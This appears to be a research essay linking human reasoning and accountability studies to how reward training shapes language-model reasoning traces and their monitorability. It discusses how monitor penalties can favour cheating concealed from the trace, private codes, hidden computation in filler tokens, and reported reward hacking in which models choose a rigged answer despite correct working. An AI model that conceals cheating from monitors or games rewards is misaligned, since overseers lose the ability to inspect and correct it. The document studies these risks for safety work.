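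Catarina Dutilh Novaes, a philosopher of logic, applies a cultural account to deduction in *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (2020). A deductive argument has to guarantee its conclusion if the premises are true, and she asks why people came to demand this when everyday decisions rarely require it. She answers that the demand came from a kind of debate between a Prover and a Skeptic. The Skeptic grants the premises and then looks for a counterexample to each step, so the Prover needs steps that allow none. The steps also have to be small and clear enough for the Skeptic to follow, and both sides have to set aside whether they believe the premises. She traces the practice to public debate in ancient Greece, and in her account a mathematician who works alone has learned to play both parts.

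This explains why written proofs include intermediate steps that don't make the conclusion any truer but help a reader check it. It doesn't establish how mathematicians use deduction now. They may rely on it to find errors that no Skeptic will ever see.

### Syllogisms without schooling

If deduction is a learned practice, people who haven't learned it should treat logical problems differently. Alexander Luria, a colleague of Vygotsky's, tested this in Central Asia in 1931 and 1932, while the Soviet government was collectivising farms and opening schools there. He told peasants that in the far north, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. Then he asked what colour the bears there were. Many who could not read declined to answer. One man said he had seen a black bear and no others, and that people like him spoke only of what they had seen. Villagers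 with even a little schooling usually said the bears were white.

Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found the same reluctance among Kpelle farmers in Liberia. An experimenter told one farmer that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr Smith is not a rice farmer, then asked whether Mr Smith is a Kpelle man. The farmer replied that he didn't know Mr Smith, and explained that a person can answer questions about someone he knows but not about a stranger. Scribner observed that this is itself sound reasoning. The farmer could draw conclusions from premises, but he would not start from the experimenter's. When people did justify their answers by the premises, those answers were usually correct.

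Schooling seems to matter more here than literacy. Scribner and Cole later studied the Vai, another Liberian people, some of whom learn a local script outside school. Schooling affected how they handled syllogisms, especially how they explained their answers, but knowing the script made little difference. School gets pupils used to answering a question from the information it contains. People can also do this without school if the setting makes clear that they should. When Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris (2005) told Brazilian adults with little or no schooling to imagine that the premises described a distant planet, they reasoned from the premises more often.

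### Argument in a Maya community

Castelain, Girotto and colleagues examined whether discussion mainly benefits schooled, affluent Westerners. *Evidence for benefits of argumentation in a Mayan indigenous population* reports two studies with members of a traditional Maya community in Guatemala. When participants reasoned alone, myside bias kept them from improving their answers. Discussion helped, and arguments for the correct answer convinced people more often than arguments for a wrong one. The argumentative theory predicts all of these results.

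In *The influence of power and reason on young Maya children's endorsement of testimony*, Castelain, Bernard and colleagues (2015) studied a population in which, according to anthropologists, adults rely on authority and seldom reason with children. Mercier cites this work among the evidence that very young children find strong arguments more persuasive than weak ones. It counts against the simplest account of how children learn this, in which parents teach them to weigh reasons by giving them reasons.

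The Maya participants got a good deal out of arguments, which would be surprising if the syllogism studies measured reasoning in general. Luria's peasants had to put their own experience aside and accept a stranger's claim about a place they had never seen, whereas people discussing a shared problem can check each argument against the problem itself. One would expect a vigilant listener to refuse to draw conclusions from an unverified claim, so the peasants' answers are compatible with a good ability to judge arguments.

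The evidence therefore fits the view that people nearly everywhere give and weigh reasons, but need practice or a special setting to reason from premises they don't believe. Castelain and colleagues go further and call myside bias and the sound evaluation of other people's arguments adaptive features of reasoning, but people could also have learned both by arguing.

### Answering to an audience

Cultural learning takes years, but an experimenter can make people accountable in a minute by telling them they will have to justify their opinions to someone. Experiments that do this are the closest human parallel to grading a model's reasoning. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed them in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that the effect of accountability depends on whether people know what the audience thinks and whether they have already committed themselves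 to a position.

In a 1983 experiment, Tetlock asked students for their thoughts on issues such as affirmative action and capital punishment. Students who expected to explain their views to a liberal or a conservative moved their stated views towards the listener's, but their thinking didn't become more complex. Students who didn't know the listener's opinions kept their positions and thought about the issues in more complex ways. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of a later article by Tetlock, calls this "preemptive self-criticism", an attempt to anticipate a critic's objections.

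People who shift towards the listener may be changing only what they say. In a National Academies chapter on intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers distinguish accountability that changes what analysts say they think from accountability that changes how they think. The better evidence for a change in thinking comes from another of Tetlock's experiments, in which participants judged a murder case. People without accountability gave too much weight to whatever evidence they read first. Those told before reading that they would have to justify their verdict didn't show this bias, and they remembered the evidence better. Being told after reading didn't remove the bias, so people apparently have to expect the questions while they take in the evidence.

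Once people have taken a position, accountability tends to make them defend it. Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger (1989) had some participants state their attitudes before listing their thoughts. Those who also expected to justify their attitudes listed more thoughts defending them and conceded less to the other side. This fits the view that rationalisation serves mainly to prepare for challenges, but it doesn't rule out the private benefit that Cushman describes, because people also rationalise when nobody will ask them for reasons. Psych Safety describes studies by Barry Staw in which people who had to account for decisions that had turned out badly put more resources into the failing course. Frederick Fox and Staw found this effect was strongest among decision-makers who had little job security and faced a sceptical board.

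Professionals also adjust to their audience. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

Even self-critical thought can make a judgement worse. When Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict students' grades, accountable participants gave more weight to irrelevant details about the students than unaccountable ones. They seem to have tried harder to use everything they knew. Lerner and Tetlock list demanding conditions for useful self-criticism. Before forming an opinion, people should learn that they will answer for it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should be well informed,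 interested in accuracy and in how people reach their judgements, and entitled to ask about their reasoning.

### Answering for the method or for the result

Outcome accountability means people answer for how accurate or successful their decisions are, while process accountability means they answer for how they reached them. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared the two in 1996, and their results were weaker than later citations sometimes suggest. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) reports that process accountability did not improve overall accuracy in either of the 1996 experiments. It improved calibration (how well people's stated probabilities matched how often they were right) in one experiment and discrimination (the ability to tell cases of one kind from cases of the other) in the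 other. Process-accountable participants also used irrelevant information more often.

Later experiments suggest that the benefit depends on the task. De Langhe's *Contingencies* (2011) reports three that he ran with Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga. In the first, 131 students made 120 predictions of how popular various mobile phones would be with elderly customers, and saw the true score after each one. The phones differed in colour, shape and number of buttons. Half the students expected to be interviewed about their strategy and evaluated on how well they justified it. The others expected to be evaluated only on accuracy.

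For some students the score was a simple sum. If a, b and c each stand for a feature and equal 1 or 0, then, apart from some random error,

popularity = 1 + 3a + 2b + c

Here a student can work out what each feature adds. For the others, the experimenters bent this scale:

popularity = 7 − ⅔ × (simple sum − 4)²

A phone with all three features and a phone with none now both score 1 for popularity, while a phone with only the first feature scores 7. No feature raises or lowers popularity on average, so it works better to remember particular phones and judge new ones by how similar they are.

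Process accountability reduced errors in the additive task but made no significant difference in the other. A second experiment, with 87 students, gave the same pattern. On the additive task, the average error was 2.46 points under process accountability and 2.73 under outcome accountability, on a scale from 0 to 10. A third experiment, with 86 participants, used only an additive task, and the average errors were 1.38 under process accountability and 1.71 under outcome accountability. Both differences are about 0.6 standard deviations, a moderate effect.

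Process accountability mainly helped people who were less inclined to analyse. In the second experiment, it helped students who scored low on a test of abstract reasoning and made no difference to those who scored high. In the third, De Langhe fitted two mathematical models to each person's predictions: an additive model, which adds up the effects of a phone's features, and a memory model, which compares the phone with remembered examples. Among participants who rated themselves low on rational thinking, process accountability improved the fit of the additive model but didn't change the fit of the memory model. The prospect of an interview apparently led these people to look for rules, which helped when the task had simple ones.

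None of the three experiments included people without accountability, so process accountability may have helped or outcome accountability may have done harm. Hoffmann and colleagues added a group without accountability. Their participants estimated how toxic different bugs were, and in 20 randomly chosen trials out of 250 in training, some of them had to explain their estimate so that another person could reproduce it. In the first experiment, the closer the other person came to their estimate, the better their chance of winning a €50 voucher. This rewarded explanations for being informative as well as for sounding good.

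Asking participants to justify their estimates made no detectable difference to their accuracy or strategy. Among the 144 participants in a task that favoured memory, the average test error was 6.2 for those who justified their estimates and 5.5 for those who didn't. In an additive task with 110 participants, the figures were 6.2 and 5.8. The test results in that task were about eleven times as probable if justification brought no improvement as if it did. The quality of participants' reasons barely predicted their accuracy, with correlations of −0.03 in the first experiment and 0.16 in the second. Participants were slightly less confident just after explaining themselves, so the request had some effect.

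Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that outcome accountability may have lowered performance in the earlier studies. Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen (1986) found one way this can happen when they asked people to judge from three course grades whether a student had graduated with honours. They gave people a simple rule that would be right 70% of the time. Those with an incentive to be accurate abandoned the rule more often and did worse than those without one. But every participant in Hoffmann's experiments earned money for accuracy, so the experiments don't completely isolate process accountability. They test the effect of adding a few requests for reasons to a strong incentive for accuracy. Twenty requests may also have been too few to change anyone's approach.

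Requests for reasons can do harm when people know more than they can put into words. Marci DeCaro and colleagues (2011) found that videotaping participants impaired their learning of categories that depend on combining several features in a way that is hard to state as a rule, but not their learning of categories with explicit rules. The camera probably led people to try out rules where none would work. In a study by Timothy Wilson and colleagues (1995), participants formed an impression of a person from 14 descriptions, and the experimenters then brought positive or negative thoughts about that person to mind. Participants who had to analyse why they liked or disliked the person shifted their judgement towards those thoughts, while those who recalled the person's past behaviour stayed closer to their first impression.

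Having to justify a choice can also draw people to the option that is easier to defend. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, cite evidence that process accountability can make people fall for decoys. A decoy is an option clearly worse than one of its rivals, and its presence makes that rival more attractive. Someone explaining their choice to an interviewer can easily say that the rival beats the decoy on every count, even though this doesn't show that it is better than the other options.

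Patil and colleagues criticize the laboratory evidence more generally, because in most of these experiments the people who had to justify their methods didn't know which methods the evaluator would approve of. Like Tetlock's students with an unknown audience, they thought more carefully, which is not surprising. Employees usually know the approved procedure and can protect themselves by following it, even when it works badly. A model trained with a process reward could do the same, since repeated scoring makes the grader's preferences predictable even if nobody states them.

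The experiments also differed in how respectfully they treated participants. Process-accountable participants typically expected an interview about their thinking, which may have suggested that the experimenter valued their views, while many outcome-accountable participants were offered only a bonus. Patil and colleagues point out that changing "we ask that you explain" to "you will be required to explain" can turn a polite request into a demand. Some of process accountability's advantage may come from these signals of respect.

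They expect the two systems to fail differently. People who answer for their methods may keep to a poor procedure and blame the rules when it fails, while those who answer for results may cut corners or manipulate the measure. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers later named these dangers "mindless conformity" and "reckless deviation" in the subtitle of *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*. Managers often assume that results are harder to fake than methods. In a field study that Patil and colleagues describe, people who distrusted a group of workers tended to want the group judged by outcomes, fearing that the workers would only pretend to follow good procedures. The study measured preferences and did not test whether outcomes are harder to fake. When participants in the same research learned that teachers under outcome accountability had altered test scores, liberals tended to blame the system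 and favour judging teachers by their methods, while conservatives tended to blame the teachers and ask for stricter accountability for results.

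## What each kind of reward should select for, in theory

People who expect to be interviewed about their reasoning can prepare for the interviewer. A model trained by outcome reward has no such audience for its reasoning, because the reward depends only on its answer. The table compares human reasoning, as the argumentative theory describes it, with ungraded and graded reasoning traces.

| | Human reasoning | Trace under outcome reward | Trace under a process reward or monitor penalty |
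|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what selects | Listeners, who accept or reject arguments | An answer checker | A scoring model or monitor, usually together with an answer checker |
| What the selector reads | The reasons | The answer or result | The trace, sometimes with the answer |
| What succeeds | Reasons that others believe | Traces that lead to accepted answers | Traces that the grader approves |
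| How fast selection works | Generations for inherited traits, years for learned habits | A small change after every batch of attempts | A small change after every batch of attempts |
| What selection starts from | Intuitive inference, speech and existing customs of argument | Habits of writing learned from human text | Habits of writing learned from human text |

According to the argumentative theory, people's reasons take the form they do because listeners evaluate them. The comparison fails for ungraded traces, which have no such listeners. Outcome reward therefore doesn't favour a convincing trace over an unconvincing one that leads to the same answer. The trace may still sound convincing because the model learned from text that people wrote for readers, so a persuasive tone is poor evidence that training rewarded persuasion.

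Vygotsky's account of private speech is a closer match, because children use talk they learned from others to solve problems by themselves. Mercier and Sperber take the dialogue-like form of reasoning as evidence that it has a social function. But if outcome reward alone made models question themselves more often in their traces, that would show the form is useful even without an audience.

In *Social Reasoning in Machines*, a master's dissertation at the University of Bath, Pecher (2026) used language models to test the argumentative theory's predictions about groups. Four models of very different sizes answered 100 multiple-choice questions designed to catch common misconceptions, then criticised one another's answers and revised their own over four rounds. Their scores rose overall and moved closer together. The improvement largely disappeared when the critics supplied irrelevant text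 or when each model revised alone. Groups of four identical models didn't improve.

There is less evidence that the models judged arguments better than they produced them. On ten sampled questions, Pecher counts 18 more correct answers out of 200 in debate than in solo revision, but the tabulated differences add up to 16, and the largest model did worse in debate. The prompts also told critics to look for errors, so some of their vigilance came from the instructions. The experiment shows that criticism can help a mixed group of models, but it involved no training, so it does not show that any reward for persuading others shaped how they reason.

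### How reward on the answer reaches the trace

Outcome reward can shape a trace that nobody reads, because the answer may depend on it. The probability that a model gives answer y is a sum over all the traces it might write first:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

Let V(z) be the chance that the model answers correctly after writing trace z. The model's overall success rate is the average of V over its possible traces, weighted by each trace's probability. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected advantage of an attempt with trace z is proportional to V(z) minus that average.

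Suppose a model adds numbers in columns on half its attempts and succeeds on 90% of those. On the other half, it writes a few encouraging remarks instead and succeeds on 30%. Its overall success rate is 60%, so column work is 30 percentage points above the average and the remarks are 30 points below it. Training will make column work more common. If both kinds of trace led to success 60% of the time, neither would have an expected advantage, and reward would not tend to make either more common.

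Outcome reward therefore selects traces for their effect on the answer, which is the main theoretical reason to expect that the model uses the trace to compute its answer. Korbak and colleagues add that an ungraded trace may contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. Mentioning a plan to cheat in an ungraded trace does not itself reduce the reward.

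But the reward doesn't determine what the words in a trace mean. Suppose a model writes "even" before answering 4 and "odd" before answering 7. If training swapped the two words, and also swapped what the model did after each, P(y | x) and the reward would stay the same. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that a model could develop a private code between its traces and its answers this way, without changing its answers overall.

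Such a code would be hard to reach in small steps. A model that started writing "odd" for even numbers would at first continue as if the numbers were odd and lose reward. Under outcome reward, the trace matters only through its effect on what the model writes next, and the model learned what words mean from human text. Ordinary meanings are therefore somewhat stable, though training could still shift them gradually.

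### Why long computations must pass through the text

Almost all leading language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Information passes up from each layer to the next, and from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back down the stack. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token, which then becomes new input. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must pass through the trace, which serves as the model's working memory.

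Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made this argument precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a network's calculation into simple operations on at most two numbers, such as addition or multiplication, and count the operations in the longest chain where each depends on the result of the one before. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the network can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest such chain between points that a person can interpret, such as the tokens of the trace.

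Strictly, the depth belongs to the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody has a practical way to find that circuit for a large network, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers, the bound is

4370 + 8 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum of about 32,000 tokens, this comes to 4,490. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps, while each token the model writes lets it start another pass of up to several thousand. Some experimental designs feed the network's internal states back in without turning them into words. If people can't interpret those states, the bound grows roughly in proportion to their number, and the model could carry out a long calculation out of sight.

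A model needs a trace to do a task that takes more dependent steps than the bound allows. We can't tell from the bound how many steps any real task takes, and a model may do a simpler task without writing anything down. Complexity theorists believe that shallow circuits can't solve some problems, including certain kinds of planning, but this belief rests on unproven conjectures and concerns problems whose size grows without limit.

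Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that a closely related measure has grown slowly across openly released models in recent years. They also report that OpenAI's chief scientist said the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, the serial argument still applies to the newest models. But a network can learn to make better use of the same depth, so some tasks that need a trace now may not need one later.

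### Traces that work without readable words

A trace can help with the answer even if its words mean nothing. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed this by replacing the trace with a row of dots. They trained a small transformer to detect whether any three strings in a list of short digit strings added up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum (so 7 + 2 + 1 counts as zero). On lists of 12 strings, a model trained to answer immediately was right 66% of the time, which is close to chance, but accuracy rose to 100% with dots between the question and the answer.

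Dots can help because the network computes something at every position, whatever token is there. At one dot it can add the first string to the second, and at another it can add the first to the third. This lets the network do more calculations in parallel, but it doesn't increase the number of steps it can do in sequence. Dots therefore can't replace a trace when each step needs the result of the one before and there are too many steps for a single pass.

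The skill was also hard to teach to the small model. The model learned it when its training included written solutions that split the puzzle into independent parts. When the steps in the written solutions depended on earlier ones, it failed to learn the skill in eight of nine runs. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, using longer lists, its accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than when it answered immediately.

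Some large models now benefit from filler without having been trained for it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two openly released models on short systems of equations. Filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason, also improved. It did so even when it wrote the filler itself, after being shown examples and told not to reason in words.

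Brauer and colleagues found the calculation's intermediate values in the network's internal activity at the filler dots. The values appeared in the same order, from lower layers to higher ones, as when the model answered immediately. In written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler computation therefore looked more like a single pass spread over many positions than like hidden step-by-step reasoning. The activity at the dots also had some effect on the answer. When the researchers replaced it with activity from a matching question, the answer changed in 35% of cases, but it became the other question's answer in only 6%.

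Outcome reward could therefore favour a longer trace partly because it gives the network more positions to compute in, whatever the words are. The network might carry out different reasoning at those positions from what the text describes. Extra positions can't be the whole explanation for long serial tasks, because the intermediate results still have to go through the tokens.

Researchers disagree about how much the words in a trace matter in practice. William Merrill, who worked on the 2024 dots experiment, told Quanta Magazine for its article *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that nothing guarantees a trace means anything. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, doubted that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful traces. The formula for P(y | x) supports both views. Reward on the answer contains no term for faithfulness,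 and a trace can raise the chance of success while leaving out much of what produced the answer.

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University goes further and compares traces to the mumbling people do to jog their memory, where the exact words hardly matter as long as they bring back something useful. Quanta Magazine reports that his laboratory replaced correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones and found no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. If a trace worked as a memory cue, its function would still be computation, because reward would keep it for making right answers more likely, but a person reading it would learn little about why it helped. The comparison is plausible for problems that resemble ones the model has already seen. It is less so for a long calculation, because words unrelated to an intermediate result can't pass that result on.

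Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would, and that some critical findings came from a quirk in models that are now obsolete. He was referring to Apple's findings that models' accuracy collapses on some tasks. Those findings don't settle whether the words of a successful trace matter.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a test for this that Fabien Roger developed. A second model rewords the trace while keeping its meaning for a human reader. If the first model then does worse, it may have relied on something in the original that a human wouldn't notice. Unfamiliar wording can also lower performance, so before testing, Roger briefly trained the first model on both the original and the reworded traces.

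### Why traces are readable at all

Pretraining, rather than the serial argument or outcome reward, explains why people can read traces. In pretraining, the model learns to predict human text and so learns to use words roughly as people do. Reinforcement learning then acts on traces that the model already has some probability of writing. Sheffield and colleagues contrast this with designs in which the training algorithm adjusts continuous internal states directly and nothing keeps the search close to human language.

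In the table's terms, human text supplies the variation and reward selects from it. GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model also pulls traces towards the language learned from human text, although developers choose how strong the penalty is. Enough small changes could still take traces far from ordinary English. Korbak and colleagues cite research from 2020 and 2022 suggesting that language models trained on outcomes can drift away from legible English. That research predates today's reasoning models, so it doesn't show how fast they drift.

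Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose two conditions for expecting text to stay readable. Training must have optimised it to imitate human writing or to look good to people, and other training incentives must be weak. Incentives that directly discourage ordinary language are worse than those that neither encourage nor discourage it. They expect current reasoning training to be much weaker than pretraining, though they don't measure this, so they think traces probably remain readable. They warn that a large increase in reinforcement learning could change this.

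Sheffield and colleagues avoid the question of balance. They count a token as a readable point if the model started with human-like text and nobody has since added new kinds of symbols or trained the model to use its tokens as another type of data. A trace still qualifies after heavy reinforcement learning, length penalties or direct grading, even if they have made it illegible. Developers can therefore calculate the measure before training begins, but it reflects the text's origin, not whether anyone can still read it.

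Readable text can also mislead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rank the traces of chatbots trained to please people as the most interpretable, because both pretraining and human approval favour ordinary language. Korbak and colleagues trust those traces less, because the pressure to look helpful and harmless applies to them as much as to any other output. Both judgements can be right, because human approval can keep words in their usual senses while making the trace a less accurate account of the model's reasoning.

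### Monitoring as a second use of the trace

A monitor needs information that the model may not need for its answer. Anwar and colleagues treat this as a problem of transfer, which in machine learning means reusing what a network learned on one task for another. Training shapes the trace to earn reward, but the monitor uses it for a different task, such as predicting whether the model will cheat. In earlier work on 26 visual tasks, transfer worked much better between some pairs of tasks than others, so success at one monitoring task is limited evidence about another.

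This is why a trace can be both informative and incomplete. In the medical task described earlier, a monitor reading the trace would be good at checking the unit conversions but bad at detecting the influence of the patient's sex, even if training had never rewarded the model for hiding anything.

Anwar and colleagues propose training traces to be more informative without choosing a particular monitoring task. Their reward compares how probable the model's output is after its own trace with its average probability after all the traces in the group. If a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of three others, the average is 0.35 and the reward is the natural logarithm of 0.8 / 0.35, or about 0.83. If the trace made no difference, so that the output was equally probable after every trace, the reward would be zero, as it should be. To discourage private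 codes, a penalty also limits changes in which outputs follow a given trace.

They tried this on a model with 7 billion parameters, using three sets of harmful requests. Two monitors then predicted from parts of the trace whether the model's response would be safe. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on safe and unsafe cases) rose by 3 to 11 percentage points in all six comparisons, although the training hadn't used safety labels or a monitor's verdicts. This supports the transfer view, at least for predicting what the model will do. Finding out why the model does it is harder, because a trace that only stated the answer in advance would predict that answer perfectly without giving the reasons for it.

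### What each pressure should add

Once developers grade the trace, V(z) is no longer all that matters. Training favours a trace when its total value is above average:

W(z) = V(z) + a × process(x, z) − b × length(z) − c × monitor(x, z)

With only the outcome reward, the last three terms are zero, and training favours whatever helps the model answer. That pressure should weaken on tasks the model can do without a trace, because V(z) is then nearly the same for every z. The trace's content there should depend mostly on habits from pretraining and on what the model learned from harder tasks.

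A process reward favors steps that look valid, even when they don't help the model find the answer. Suppose a model can solve an easy problem in a single pass, and it gets the right answer equally often whether it writes a brief note or a tidy derivation that it doesn't use. A grader looking for valid steps will prefer the derivation. After training on many problems, the model writes such derivations partly because graders approved of earlier ones, which makes justification a function of the trace in the historical sense. The conflict should be smaller on hard problems. If the model needs the steps to find the answer, valid steps will tend to raise both the grader's score and the chance of a correct answer. Korbak and colleagues accordingly see process rewards as a possible way to make models reason more safely, but also as a risk to what traces reveal.

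A length penalty subtracts b from the reward for each token, so a passage of k tokens raises the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than b × k. With b at 0.0001, a 200-token check reduces the reward by 0.02, so it must improve the success rate by more than two percentage points. A 20-token remark that the model is following a hint reduces the reward by 0.002. If leaving the remark out doesn't affect the answer, selection will tend to remove it, whereas outcome reward alone would have been neutral. The penalty also discourages padding and unused derivations, so a larger share of the remaining text may contribute to the answer. But it favors any shorthand the model can follow, whether or not people can.

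A monitor penalty has the least predictable effect, because a model can avoid it by behaving better or by writing its reasoning differently. In the invented example below, success adds 1 to the reward and a flag from the monitor subtracts 1.

| What the model does | Success rate | Flagged by the monitor | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 40% | 0% | 0.4 |
| Cheats and says so in the trace | 100% | 90% | 0.1 |
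| Cheats without saying so, when the cheat needs little planning | 80% | 10% | 0.7 |
| Cheats without saying so, when the cheat needs a written plan | 30% | 10% | 0.2 |

The penalty selects for concealment if the cheat needs little planning. If the cheat needs a written plan, honest work earns more reward and the penalty does what the developer intended. The serial argument applies here too, because long computations are the hardest for a model to do without writing them in its trace. A model could get round this by using a private code, but it would first have to find one. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in some of the attempts, so a model that never cheats during training without revealing it in the trace won't learn to do so from the penalty, however much reward it would earn.

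Tetlock's students faced a similar choice when they knew their listener's politics, and they adjusted what they said but did not think in more complex ways. They had to guess what the listener would approve of, whereas a model receives a score on every attempt, so training can fit its traces closely to what a particular monitor fails to detect.

### Pressure on traces that nobody grades

Process rewards, length penalties and monitor penalties put direct pressure on the trace because the developer computes them from its text. Setting a, b and c to zero removes that pressure but leaves indirect pressure, for example through the shared weights described earlier. The shared weights should have less effect if the network has learned to treat traces and answers differently.

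Outcome reward can also shape the trace through the trace's influence on the answer. Suppose a grader sees only the answer and marks it down for any mention of cheating. A model that has discussed cheating in its trace is more likely to mention it in the answer, so candid traces have a lower V(z). Outcome reward will then select against them even though no grader has read one, so hiding traces from the grader only partly protects them.

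Korbak and colleagues identify two further routes, both involving people. If human raters see traces alongside answers, the traces may affect which answers they prefer. A reward model trained on those preferences then passes them on to later models without processing any traces. Developers may also use a monitor to find tasks where models cheat, and repair those tasks before the next training run. Since they would find only the cheating that shows up in traces, the remaining loopholes would be the ones that earlier models exploited without writing about it.

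## Training experiments that reward only the final answer

Several groups have tested the predictions about outcome reward by using it to train small, openly released models and examining the models' traces throughout training. The clearest results come from comparing tasks where a trace helps with tasks where it doesn't.

### Does the answer come to depend on the trace?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights, on 40 tasks that a program can score, such as rotating a matrix or solving a small sudoku. The model could follow instructions but had no earlier training in writing reasoning traces. To measure how far its answers depended on its traces, they cut each trace off after its first k tokens and made the model answer at once. Let p_k be the probability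 that it then gives its original answer, and p_T the probability after the whole trace of T tokens. The causal importance of the trace is

causal importance = (1/T) × Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) measures how far apart the two probabilities are. If the answer is equally probable wherever the researchers cut the trace, the score is 0. If its probability is 0.1 throughout the first half of the trace and 0.9 throughout the second half, the score is about 0.18 with natural logarithms.

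Training lowered causal importance on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 tasks it ended below 0.1. Yu and colleagues conclude that where the score was close to zero, the model had in effect settled on its answer before writing the trace, so the trace was a justification or a by-product of training. The score alone can't establish this, because it also depends on how much the model writes after it has found the answer. If the probability jumped from 0.1 to 0.9 after the first tenth of the trace, the score would be only about 0.04, even though the model needed that first tenth.

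Yu and colleagues got better evidence by training new copies of the model on the same tasks with a prompt that made them answer immediately. They also deleted the answer from each original trace and scored the traces for sufficiency, which is how often another model, GPT-4o mini, reaches the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and question together. On tasks where causal importance and sufficiency both ended below 0.15, the copies that answered immediately were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the models that wrote traces, so writing a trace gave no advantage that reward could select for. On the other tasks, the models that wrote traces were 18 points ahead, which supports computation as the trace's function.

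Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. On a geometry task, for example, the traces began to include slopes, line equations and the final intersection. On a matrix task, accuracy also rose, but the traces shrank to vague plans that left out the intermediate matrices.

The effect of the reward also depended on what the model wrote before reinforcement learning, because the reward could favour useful working only once the model sometimes produced it. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero and trained the model to imitate solutions written by a stronger model, o3-mini, with the final answers left out. They then applied the same outcome reward. Without any examples, causal importance fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 during reinforcement learning, and accuracy levelled off near 30%. With 64 examples,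 causal importance reached about 0.4 and accuracy was also higher.

Changes in a single training run may be noise. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that decide when to act and when to abstain, and found that rewarding accuracy alone barely changed how much they depended on reasoning. Three runs with that same reward differed more from one another than runs with different rewards did. The pattern across 40 tasks is therefore better evidence than the change on any one task.

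### Correct working, wrong answer

A model can also work out the right answer in its trace and then give a different one. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) produced this behaviour in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into questions with four options and, during training, always made option A the correct one. The reward was therefore always accurate, but a model could earn it in full by choosing A without solving anything. They then tested the trained models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled.

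Qwen2.5-1.5B now chose A on about 99% of the test questions, and its accuracy was about 26%, close to chance. Some models still solved the problems in their traces. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, and then answered A. A GPT-4.1 mini judge found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice on 66% of this model's test questions. The maximum for a model that always chose A would be about 75%, because A would be right on about a quarter of the questions. A stricter check, which compared only the last number in the trace with the correct answer, gave 19%, so the true frequency is uncertain. The judge found the mismatch less often in larger Qwen models, on 10% of questions for the 7-billion-weight model and 5% for the 14-billion-weight one.

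These traces neither determined the chosen letter nor justified it, and the model gained nothing by hiding why it chose A. They are best seen as a habit from earlier training that no longer had a function in this task. The reward did not depend on whether the trace and the answer agreed, so it did nothing to keep them consistent.

The order of training probably contributed. Mishra and colleagues trained the models first to give only a letter, then to answer before reasoning, and finally to reason before answering. The models could therefore have learned to choose A before their answers could depend on a trace. The habit was reversible in some models. Another 200 training steps with shuffled options nearly eliminated the mismatch in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the judge still found it on 25% of questions for the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

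### An early rise in monitorability

Outcome reward sometimes makes traces more informative for a while, even though it doesn't reward them for that. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). According to Xiong and colleagues' summary, traces improved early in training, but the improvement later stopped or partly reversed. Guan and colleagues found a similar pattern.

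Xiong and colleagues investigated how general this pattern is. They trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had made by distillation, training it to imitate a larger model's outputs. Both models could already write long traces. The training lasted 800 steps and used mathematics, code, science or instruction-following tasks, or mixtures of them. In the instruction-following tasks, the response had to meet requirements that a program could check. The reward covered only accuracy and format.

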